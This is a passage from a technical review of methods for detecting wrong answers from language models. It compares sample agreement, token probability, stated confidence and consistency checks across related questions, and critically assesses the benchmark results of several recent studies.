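Accepting only high-agreement answers would cut the error rate from 48% to 36% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 52% to 48% for the full GPT-4.1. The 95% interval around the latter 48% runs from 40% to 56%, so the true benefit for GPT-4.1 could be zero. When three quarters of the answers have nearly full agreement, the score can't separate them much. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran it, so these errors weren't caused by one person's prompt.

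AIME has a thousand possible answers, so samples rarely agree by chance. Mean agreement on AIME ranged from 0.39 to 0.61, and each model's correlation was higher than on GPQA. The full GPT-4.1 still had the lowest correlation, at 0.31.

The participants did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini model (0.89 against 0.82) with the same accuracy. Its correlation was again lower (0.35 against 0.41), but with only 48 questions this difference could easily be due to chance. Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. In both families, the larger model repeated its answers more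 without being more accurate, but this evidence is only suggestive because the samples were small and covered just two families.

Ding compared agreement with two other signals on 50 GPQA questions, all answered by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Signal | Questions scored | Rank correlation with correctness (95% interval) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 |
| Verbalized confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 |
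| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the signals. Verbalized confidence's AURC of 0.30 is not comparable with the other two values, though it appears to be by far the best, because the program failed to extract a usable rating on 11 questions and Ding describes the remaining 39 as a favorable subset. On AIME, the program could extract ratings for only 3 of 50 questions, and P(True) had a correlation of just 0.12.

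### Stated confidence in recent models

Verbalized confidence was the weakest signal on average in Gabriel and Wang's table, but its performance varied widely. For Qwen2.5 it was about as good as the first-token score on TriviaQA, while for Llama 3.1 it scored barely above 0.6 on both datasets.

Models often give nearly every answer the same confidence rating. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that only 3% to 13% of numerical ratings fell below the top of the scale. AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and that modest ranking power came entirely from the few lower ratings. An operator cannot set a useful threshold when up to 97% of answers have the same score.

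Larger and newer models can fail in another way. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten texts about happiness and asked them to match the texts to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Lee chose texts that run against stereotype, and the 17-year-old wrote the most formal one. Over repeated sessions with varied framing, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was as follows.

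| Model | Mean confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | −0.27 |

A negative value means a model tended to state more confidence when it was wrong. But Lee's figures rest on only three texts, so a model that consistently states high confidence in one wrong match will produce a negative correlation however many sessions it runs. The significance tests also treat matches from the same session as independent. The experiment shows that stated confidence can be useless or misleading on a task built to trigger a stereotype, but not how often this happens on ordinary questions.

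Lee's repeated sessions allow a rough comparison, although Lee did not set out to measure sample agreement. When the texts came without any framing, DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88. It assigned the 17-year-old's text to the 28-year-old in 25 of 42 sessions, to the 45-year-old in 13 and to the right person in 4. Its most common answer appeared in only 60% of sessions. The order of the texts varied between sessions, so these were not strictly repeats of one prompt. Still, the variation in answers showed considerable uncertainty that the stated confidence did not reflect.

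*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in tasks where a model may decline to answer, the model's stated confidence tracks whether it later answers or abstains more closely than whether its answer is right. This limits the use of stated confidence for detecting errors.

Other results are more favorable, especially on mathematics. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), average AUROCs on mathematics tasks ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 across stated confidence, sample agreement and combinations of the two, depending on the task and the number of samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the confidence values corresponding to the ten possible first digits, weighted by each digit's probability, so the score does not depend on the one digit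 the model happens to write. Calibration training raised the AUROC of this score from 0.84 to 0.88 on tasks like those in the training data. The performance of stated confidence in recent models varies too much for a general conclusion, so an operator would have to test it on the model and the kind of question at hand.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training might improve stated confidence where it is unreliable. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. However, the 0.04 comes from numbers the models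 wrote and the 0.73 from a linear readout of their internal activations, so training may not account for the whole improvement.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was measuring. They compared it with accuracy and with what they call output consistency:

output consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M answer options. The formula is the same as the one for first-token confidence, except that it uses the answer options instead of the 100 most likely tokens. The score therefore comes from token probabilities and needs no repeated sampling. It equals 1 when the model assigns all the probability to one option, even if that option is wrong.

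On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On average, the correlation with output consistency was higher by 0.12 on the academic and medical questions, and the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27 on arithmetic.

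Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The arithmetic test problems were of a type between those used in training, while topics such as ophthalmology were new. Models trained on arithmetic switched to following output consistency when they were given academic or medical questions. The same shift appeared gradually across individual questions as they became less similar to the training data.

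On unfamiliar topics, trained confidence largely reproduces a number that anyone with access to the token probabilities could compute, and it misses confident errors in the same way. A correlation of 0.94 leaves some room for extra information, but Yax and colleagues did not test whether confidence and output consistency together predict errors better than output consistency alone. On familiar topics, trained confidence can add more information, because labeled examples have in effect taught the model where it tends to make mistakes.

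*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample "self-consistency" in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The entropy of the first token scored 0.701 and the model's original stated confidence 0.554. The apparently near-perfect result for sampling is well above the 0.724 to 0.778 that sample agreement scored in Gabriel and Wang's three larger models on questions from the same source.

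The 0.999 probably measures how many samples are correct, not how much they agree. Cacioli gives no separate formula for the test questions, but explains the result by noting that questions the model gets right in all ten samples are almost always right on another attempt, while questions it never gets right are almost always wrong. Like Neighbor-Consistency Belief, this count requires the answer key, so a real detector could not compute it. If all ten samples say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, sample agreement is 1, but the number of correct samples is 0, which correctly identifies the error.

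For the study's main result, Cacioli trained the model to state a confidence based on the same count, which raised the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.774. Since the training targets came from the answer key, this is better described as the model learning to predict its own accuracy, much as in the experiments of Yax and colleagues. Cacioli instead describes it as compressing ten samples into one pass and recovering 77.5% of their power. The gain was smaller on MMLU, which was not part of the training, with an AUROC of 0.616.

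The result needs replication. Cacioli's preregistered version excluded questions whose majority answer was wrong, and it lowered the AUROC to 0.509. Cacioli later included those questions, which produced the improvement, but the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57% to 50%, so training altered the answers as well as the confidence.

### Long reasoning

Repeated sampling can help more when a model reasons at length, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning already written. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines token-level scores, including the gap between the model's top two candidates for each token, by pairing right responses with wrong ones. The right response had the larger gap in 80% of pairs that answered different questions, but in only 58% of pairs that answered the same question. About 99% of all pairs involve different questions,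 so the overall AUROC of 0.799 mostly reflects comparisons between questions.

Token-level certainty in long reasoning therefore mainly reflects how hard a question is. It still helps a system that answers each question once decide which answers to withhold, but it helps little in judging whether a particular line of reasoning on a given question went wrong.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* tests a method that restarts the model from part of its own reasoning, generates the rest again, and checks whether the answer is the same. Among responses to the same problem, this score typically had an AUROC of around 0.7, and it was the best of the signals compared in 15 of 20 combinations of model and test. Self-certainty, a token-based score, ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 and fell below 0.5 in eight of the 20 combinations.

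Ding's results suggest that reasoning also makes ordinary sample agreement somewhat more informative, at least on GPQA. Instructing GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the correlation between agreement and correctness from 0.26 to 0.38, although the interval for the difference includes zero in one of his two analyses. On AIME, the correlation rose only from 0.55 to 0.58.

None of these studies of long reasoning fits a model with both sample agreement and token probability to measure what agreement adds across questions, the way Gabriel and Wang did for short answers. The evidence still indicates which baseline to use when testing whether related questions help detect errors. For short factual answers, the baseline should be a good token-probability score, since ten more samples add only about 0.02 to its AUROC. For long reasoning, or where token probabilities are unavailable, the baseline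 should include sample agreement from as many model calls as the related questions use. Where agreement is already close to its maximum, as with GPT-4.1 on GPQA, more samples of the same prompt will mostly return the same answers, and asking a different question has the most potential to reveal an error.

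## Comparisons of related questions with single-question signals

A rewording is the related question closest to the original, and *SAC3* tests whether rewordings expose errors that repeated sampling of the original question misses. The main experiments use GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and compare ten answers to reworded questions with ten answers to the original.

### Rewordings against repeated samples

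The method has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 writes ten rewordings, and the system drops any that GPT-3.5 then judges to differ in meaning from the original. For "Is 3691 a prime number?", one rewording is "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?"
2. GPT-3.5 answers each remaining question once.
3. GPT-3.5 compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer. The score is the share of these pairs that do not match the original pair.

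The last step compares question-answer pairs because rewording a question can reverse the right answer. Since 3691 is prime, the right answer to the original question is "yes", but to "Does 3691 have any other factors?" it is "no". Comparing the answers alone would show a false conflict. For the baseline, GPT-3.5 answers the original question ten more times at a temperature of 1, and the same comparison gives the share of samples that differ from the original answer.

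The researchers first used two sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number is prime, and the other asked whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a particular college. Half the questions came with a right answer and half with a wrong one.

| AUROC | Ten repeated samples | Ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Senators | 0.561 | 0.997 |

These results are weaker evidence than they appear because every item in a set has the same right answer. The numbers are all prime, so the answer is always yes, and the answer about the senators is always no. A rule that flags every "no" about primes and every "yes" about senators would therefore have an AUROC of 1 without querying the model. The researchers also wrote the wrong answers themselves instead of collecting the model's own mistakes.

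GPT-3.5 could do almost as well without knowing which numbers are prime, because every number in the set is prime. Suppose it answers 95% of the reworded questions as if the number were prime, whatever the number is. A right answer then conflicts with about 5% of the rewordings and a wrong answer with about 95%, so the AUROC is close to 1. If half of the numbers were composite, the right answer for those would be "no", which would conflict with 95% of the rewordings, and the AUROC for the whole set would fall to 0.5.

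One published example suggests that something similar may have happened with the senators. The model's original answer wrongly states that Quentin Burdick, a senator from North Dakota, attended MIT. In response to two rewordings of the question, the model said that it lacked up-to-date information and knew of no such senator. That disclaimer conflicts with the wrong answer, but it would conflict just as much with a correct answer if such a senator had existed.

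The researchers defend the artificial answers by arguing that GPT-3.5 usually gives answers of the same form and that a detector should work on answers from any source. Neither argument addresses the fact that the right answer is always the same.

A second version of the test contains only wrong answers. Rewordings flagged 93% of those about primes and 97% of those about senators, while repeated samples flagged 48% and 30%. (The introduction of *SAC3* presents this 97% as an AUROC.) This version cannot measure false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. But the results show that GPT-3.5 tended to repeat the wrong answer about senators when the wording stayed the same, and rarely did so when the wording changed. The effect was smaller in other models, with rewordings flagging 62% of the wrong answers about senators from GPT-4 and 66% from Google's PaLM 2.

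### Open-ended questions and a second model

The open-ended tests are more informative because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and the researchers labeled them by hand. The tests used 250 answers to questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 250 to questions from NQ-open, a set of factual questions on many topics. The researchers also had a second model, Guanaco 33B, answer the original questions and the rewordings, and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's original answers.

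| AUROC | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten repeated samples | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Ten rewordings | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Guanaco's answers only | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewordings plus Guanaco's answers | 0.870 | 0.772 |

*SAC3* reports gains of 0.138 on HotpotQA and 0.067 on NQ-open, but only the NQ-open gain comes entirely from rewording the questions. On HotpotQA, rewordings account for 0.071 of the gain, and the rest comes from replacing GPT-3.5's answers with Guanaco's. On NQ-open, Guanaco's answers did worse than the rewordings, and combining the two was no better than using the rewordings alone. A smaller second model, Falcon 7B, scored 0.830 on HotpotQA and 0.675 on NQ-open, both below the scores from repeated samples. A second model can therefore help detect errors that the first one repeats, but only on questions it can answer well. An operator would need labeled answers to decide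 how much weight to give the second model's answers.

Rewording the question raises AUROC by about 0.07. If roughly half of the 250 answers are wrong, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so a single gain of this size could be partly due to chance. The gains with GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were similar, from 0.048 to 0.075, although these tests reused the same two question sets. Both methods use ten answers, so the number of answers cannot explain the difference, but the rewording method also needs extra calls to write and check the questions. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

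*SAC3* did not test token probability, because the method is meant for systems that do not reveal it, so its gain over repeated samples does not show that it adds to model confidence. In Gabriel and Wang's comparison, the first-token score had an AUROC 0.027 higher than sample agreement on average. A method with a gain of 0.07 over agreement might therefore also outperform token probability, but Gabriel and Wang used different models and questions from those in *SAC3*.

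The results also include verbalized confidence, which GPT-3.5 stated in the last step, when it judged whether two question–answer pairs matched. This is confidence in the comparison rather than in the original answer, so it can't serve as the missing baseline. With rewordings, it had an AUROC of 0.814 on HotpotQA and 0.785 on NQ-open, almost the same as the plain score, as one would expect from a different version of the same check.

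### Asking who wrote an invented paper

A consistency check can ask about a detail of the answer, which requires a new fact, instead of rewording the original question. Agrawal compared this approach with asking a model directly whether its answer was real. Six models each listed five books or articles on each of 200 computer science topics, for 1,000 titles per model. The study counted a title as real if a Bing search for the exact phrase returned any result. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

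The direct check is to ask the model whether the title exists. One template contains only that question, another adds that a language model produced the reference, and a third also shows other references for comparison. Each model answered each template ten times at a temperature of 1, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. This is close to P(True), but it estimates the probability of "yes" by sampling answers instead of reading it from the token probabilities.

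The indirect check asks a model for the authors in three separate sessions. The same model then rates how much the author lists overlap, from 0% to 100%, and the score is the average rating. Agrawal compares this to questioning witnesses separately, where open questions make it hard for them to agree on an invented story.

| Model | Invented titles | Best single check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | Existence, plain template |
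| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 60% | Authors |
| Llama 2 70B | 66% | Authors |
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | Existence, second template |
| GPT-3 | 74% | Authors |
| Llama 2 13B | 77% | Existence, second template |

For GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.887 with the plain existence question and 0.878 with the author question. With 1,000 titles, each value has a standard error of about 0.01, so the two checks performed equally well. Agrawal also lists author scores for 30 real and 30 invented titles from ChatGPT, which give an AUROC of 0.81. The equivalent lists for GPT-4 give 0.92, somewhat above the 0.878 for all its titles, so the ChatGPT value is only approximate. The checks worked poorly for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models, and worst for Llama 2 7B.

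More importantly, averaging the author score with the mean of the three existence scores gave the highest AUROC for all six models, including those where one of the checks was clearly weaker. More computation is unlikely to explain the average's advantage over the existence questions, which already use 30 answers, because a few more samples would hardly change the share of "yes" answers. The author question must therefore have added information that the existence questions lacked. This is one of the more direct signs that a related question can add to a model's judgment of its own answer.

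This conclusion is limited because the experiment did not include the title's token probability, which might already contain some of the same information. References may also suit this check unusually well, because only a real title has a fixed list of authors. Agrawal suggested asking for "notable, distinguishing details" in other domains but did not test the idea.

Some invented titles passed the check because they resembled real ones. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it in all three sessions to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. As with shared errors caused by a question's wording, separate sessions cannot expose an invention when the title suggests the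 same author each time.

False alarms were common for ChatGPT, where 8 of the 30 real titles had an author score of zero, compared with 2 of 30 for GPT-4. A model may have seen a book's title often enough to reproduce it without having learned who wrote it. In that case the author question measures how much the model has learned about the book, and an obscure real book scores much like an invented one. Of ChatGPT's 30 invented titles, 23 also scored zero, so the check cannot rank them below the 8 real ones.

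### Questions about the facts in an answer

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that generates related questions from the answer itself. It splits the answer into sentences and picks out the named entities, such as people, places and dates. A small model then writes a question for each entity, using the sentence as context. The language model answers these questions, and GPT-4.1 mini checks whether each new answer matches the original entity.

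If an answer states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, one related question is which years Argentina won. A reply of 1978, 1986 and 2022 conflicts with the original answer and shows that 2006 is probably wrong.

In a second step, ConFactCheck runs a statistical test on each entity that matched, comparing the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the new answer with a uniform distribution. If the test finds no clear difference, the method still flags the entity, because the model was unsure when it repeated the fact. ConFactCheck therefore combines consistency and confidence.

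Gupta and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They reran the rewording check from *SAC3* and ran SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further samples of the same prompt. The table uses the stronger version of SelfCheckGPT, which prompts a language model to make the comparison. It omits the other two methods, which rely on word-level features and on the model's internal activations. The table includes results on WebQA, a set of simpler factual questions.

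| AUC-PR | NQ-open, Llama | NQ-open, Qwen | HotpotQA, Llama | HotpotQA, Qwen | WebQA, Llama | WebQA, Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Repeated samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Key facts, matching only | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Key facts with probability check | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

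AUC-PR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A useless score has an AUC-PR roughly equal to the overall error rate, while its AUROC is about 0.5. AUC-PR values are therefore not comparable with AUROCs or across columns with different error rates.

A high error rate can make a weak AUC-PR look strong, because a useless score has an AUC-PR about equal to the error rate. Gupta and colleagues also tested three Phi-3 models and reported their error rates. For the smallest, the method had an AUC-PR of 0.69 on NQ-open, where 65% of the answers were wrong, and 0.74 on HotpotQA, where 69% were wrong. Both are only about 0.05 above the error rate. For the two larger models, the margin was between 0.12 and 0.17.

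Rewordings did worse than repeated samples in five of the six columns, the opposite of the result in *SAC3*. But the comparison used only 2 rewordings against 20 samples, and two rewordings allow only three possible scores, which produces many ties. The number of samples may not fully explain the result, since SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 on WebQA with Llama using either 5 or 20 samples. The rerun neither overturns the earlier result nor independently supports it.

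The third row of the table gives the scores for related questions alone, which beat repeated samples in one column, tied in two and lost in three. The full method comes out ahead on average, by 0.02, only with the probability check. Adding the check raised the score by between 0.01 and 0.10, so confidence added something to consistency. Gupta and colleagues do not report the score of token probability alone, so we can't tell from their results whether consistency adds something to confidence.

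The choice of facts also mattered little. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the named entities with randomly chosen words, the mean score fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. One possible reason is that a generated question can be the same as the original. In their worked example, the user asks who won the World Cup in 2022, the model answers "Argentina", and the question generated for "Argentina" is the user's question again. Part of the method's success may therefore come from asking the same question again at a low temperature.

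The other questions in that example show the opposite weakness. "When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup?" produces all three winning years, which the method treats as a conflict with "2022" although both answers are right. The method can also flag a right answer because the model added a wrong detail. One response correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but put its construction in 1952, several decades too late. The method found the wrong date, but the benchmark counted this as a false alarm because the question asked only for the name.

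Using a second model brought no clear benefit here. When Qwen answered the questions about Llama's output, AUC-PR was 0.02 lower on NQ-open and 0.03 lower on WebQA than when Llama checked itself. When Llama answered the questions about Qwen's output, AUC-PR was 0.01 higher on NQ-open and 0.01 lower on WebQA than when Qwen checked itself. The two models are of similar size and may share many errors, so this result does not contradict the large gain from Guanaco on HotpotQA.

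The labels add some uncertainty because GPT-4.1 mini decided which original answers were right, and two human annotators disagreed with it on 7% to 17% of the items they checked. The same model also judged whether the key facts matched, so its mistakes could favor the key-facts method. Repeated samples did better than key facts on longer texts, where the dataset came with human labels. On biographies written by GPT-3, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 and 0.90, against 0.86 and 0.85 for key facts.

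### A direct comparison with token probability

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, compare a consistency check with token probability on the same answers. After the model answers a question normally, they have it answer the same question again, starting with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". A separate model, trained to recognize entailment and contradiction, compares the two replies. The score is its contradiction rating minus its entailment rating.

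The language model was text-davinci-003, an older version of GPT-3. Joo and colleagues tested it on 5,949 HotpotQA questions and 3,610 from NQ-open.

| AUROC | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.739 | 0.680 |
| Entropy of the samples | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |
| SelfCheckGPT, eight samples | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Opening "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
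| Opening "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Lower of the two opening scores | 0.717 | 0.726 |

On NQ-open, both openings beat every confidence signal, and the uncertain one beat token probability by 0.061. With several thousand questions, a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance. On HotpotQA, the best opening was ahead by only 0.007, and the uncertain opening was slightly worse than token probability. The best opening differs between the two datasets, so an operator choosing one in advance could not count on getting the highest value on both. Choosing "It must be" would still have given gains of 0.007 on HotpotQA and 0.043 on NQ-open.

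The check needs one additional reply, while SelfCheckGPT used eight and did no better than token probability, so extra samples don't explain these gains. The gains also don't come from a second language model that knows the answers, because the entailment model only compares the texts. But the token-probability baseline may be weaker than it could be, because Joo and colleagues normalize it by length, and summing worked better than averaging in Phalod's multiple-choice tests. That finding would need a separate test on open-ended answers.

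In a smaller sample, people judged whether the second reply was consistent with the first. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Questions and opening | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, "It must be" | 17% | 67% |
| HotpotQA, "I am not sure but it could be" | 12% | 55% |
| NQ-open, "It must be" | 11% | 59% |
| NQ-open, "I am not sure but it could be" | 10% | 57% |

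Wrong answers were about four to six times as likely to change as right answers. On the HotpotQA sample, where 65% of the answers were wrong, keeping only the answers that did not change after the opening "It must be" would retain half of them and reduce the error rate to 43%. The human judgments for that opening correspond to an AUROC of 0.75, almost the same as the 0.746 the entailment model achieved on the larger set. A better tool for comparing the replies would therefore probably not help much. The main limit is that a third or more of the wrong answers did not change.

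These change rates are not adjusted for confidence, which accounts for part of the difference between right and wrong answers. The model was often already unsure about the answers that changed. With the uncertain opening on HotpotQA, the average entropy across ten samples was 0.70 for answers that changed and 0.41 for those that did not.

Joo and colleagues also tested whether other signals could separate right from wrong among the answers that stayed the same. The change in token probability after adding an opening was mostly useless, with an AUROC near 0.5 and a maximum of 0.607. The entropy of the samples did better. Confidence therefore still helped when consistency was held fixed, as it did in ConFactCheck. They did not test whether consistency helps among answers with similar token probabilities, and they did not combine the two signals.

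A changed opening is also a very mild form of related question, since the model still sees the same question and may repeat an error that the question suggests. Asking about an implication, such as whether the capital of Australia is inland, would move further from the original prompt. None of these four studies tests implications or prerequisites as separate kinds of question, so their results cannot show whether checks are more useful when they are logically further from the original question.

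## Studies that combine consistency and confidence

Agrawal's averaged score for invented references combined a model's judgment of its own answer with its answers to a different question. Most studies of combined scores instead measure "consistency" as agreement among repeated samples of one prompt, which is a form of confidence. A gain from such a combination shows that two confidence signals are better than one, but not that related questions would also help, because repeated sampling and related questions miss different errors.

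### Four ways to combine two scores

The simplest method averages the two scores. This works only if both have a similar scale, since otherwise the score with the larger spread determines the order. A rank average, which Ding also used, replaces each score with its position among all the answers. This removes the scale problem, but it discards the size of the differences and needs a batch of answers to rank. Multiplying the scores also avoids the scale problem, because doubling one score for every answer doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. The fourth method trains a classifier on labeled answers to learn how much weight to give each score. The classifier can learn that a high score suggests an error, but its weights may suit only the kinds of questions it was trained on.

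The next example uses two uncertainty scores, where lower is better. The first is −log p, where p is the probability of the answer. The second, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average dissimilarity between the answer and further samples.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| −log p | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.053 | 0.036 |
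| Average | 0.303 | 0.229 |

Probability alone ranks A above B, but the product ranks B above A. B's −log p is 3.4 times A's, but A's dissimilarity is five times B's, so A has the larger product and ranks lower. The average also favors B, while a rank average ties the two answers because each ranks first on one measure. If A's probability were 0.95, its product would fall to 0.026 and the product would again rank A first, but the average would still favor B.

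Multiplying uncertainties can hide self-consistent errors. If every sample matches the answer, the dissimilarity is zero, so the product is also zero, however low the answer's probability. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample therefore gets the lowest possible uncertainty score. With an average, a low probability would still raise the score.

### Token probability with stated confidence

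Some combinations involve no further samples or questions at all. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, combine token probability with verbalized confidence in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The models answer multiple-choice questions about pictures and state a probability for each option. Dang and colleagues then compute what they call "cross-channel consistency":

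agreement = exp(−(p − s)² / τ)

Here p is the token probability of the chosen option, s is the stated probability, and τ sets how quickly the score falls as p and s diverge. The score is computed from p and s, which the method already has, and does not measure consistency across questions. It equals 1 whether p and s are both 0.3 or both 0.9.

Dang and colleagues use a logistic regression to combine these three scores with two others that describe how the probability is spread over the options. They fit it on one set of questions and test it on another. They don't allow negative weights because they assume that a higher score should never count against an answer.

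The combination improved calibration more clearly than ranking. For six of the models on three general benchmarks, it had a lower calibration error than either signal alone in all 18 cases. Its AUROC was higher than that of the better signal in nine cases and lower in nine, with differences ranging from -0.045 to 0.044 and averaging close to zero. Token probability was the better signal in all 18 cases, so using it alone would have ranked answers about as well on average. In several cases, stated confidence ranked answers worse than guessing, and a regression without negative weights can ignore such a signal but cannot reverse it.

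### Answer probability multiplied by similarity to samples

Repeated samples at least bring in new output from the model. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the model's uncertainty about an answer by the answer's average dissimilarity to M further samples:

CoCoA = u × [(1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂) + … + (1 − s_M)] / M

The first factor, u, comes from token probabilities. It can be −log p for the whole answer, −log p divided by the number of tokens, or the average entropy of the token distributions. Each s is a smaller language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how similar the answer is to one sample. The samples all come from the original prompt, so the method uses no related questions.

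The formula draws on minimum Bayes risk, a framework that scores an answer by its expected loss against the other answers the model might have given. If every different answer counts as a loss of 1, the risk is 1 − p. If the loss is the dissimilarity between the answers, the risk is the second factor of the formula. The framework therefore motivates each factor separately but not multiplying them, so that choice needs experimental support.

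Vashurin and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering sets, two translation sets and one summarization set. They used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as a system withholds its least certain ones, up to half of the total. Withholding answers at random scores 0 and withholding them in perfect order, worst first, scores 1, so the values are not comparable with AUROCs. The table shows the results for greedy answers, with −log p as the first factor.

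| Task | Model | Probability alone | Similarity alone | Product | Gain over probability | Gain over similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Questions | Mistral 7B | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Questions | Falcon 3 7B | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 | 0.120 | 0.098 |
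| Translation | Mistral 7B | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.497 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Translation | Falcon 3 7B | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.505 | 0.149 | 0.089 |
| Summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.050 | 0.354 |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B | 0.287 | 0.051 | 0.330 | 0.043 | 0.279 |
| Summaries | Falcon 3 7B | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.257 | 0.056 | 0.031 |

The product beats both parts in every row, and also with the other two versions of u. On questions, however, it beats the better part by only 0.014 to 0.034. The gains are largest in translation, where quality is measured by a graded score, so they show that the product ranks good and poor translations better, not that it detects wrong answers better. The very large gains over similarity on summaries are mostly because similarity was a weak signal there for two of the models.

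The extra samples alone do not seem to explain the gain over probability. Another method in the comparison averages −log p over the samples. On questions, it scored between 0.310 and 0.414, and for every model it did worse than the probability of the single greedy answer. This may be because the average describes the whole range of answers the model might give, which makes it less useful for judging a particular one.

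Vashurin and colleagues report no error bars and argue that three models on seven datasets amount to 21 independent runs. But the models answered the same questions, so the runs are not fully independent. The consistent direction of the results is reassuring, although the smallest gains could still be noise.

Whether the combination helps also depends on which answer is judged and how confidence is measured. When the researchers judged the most probable of several samples instead of the greedy answer, the product with −log p did worse than similarity alone on questions for all three models (0.529 against 0.626 for Falcon). When they divided −log p by the number of tokens, the product again beat both parts, scoring 0.020 to 0.036 above the better one. Much of the difference came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with long worked solutions, where the total probability depends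 heavily on length.

Vashurin and colleagues also conclude that a product works better than a sum. With −log p, the product averages 0.471 over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and the sum averages 0.415. But they added the raw scores, and −log p can be far larger than 1 for a long text while dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the sum is then little more than −log p. On summaries, the sum scored 0.330, 0.290 and 0.203 for the three models, almost exactly the same as probability alone. With the per-token version of −log p, whose scale is closer to that of dissimilarity, the sum averages 0.461 and the product 0.462. The product's advantage is therefore mainly that it needs no rescaling.

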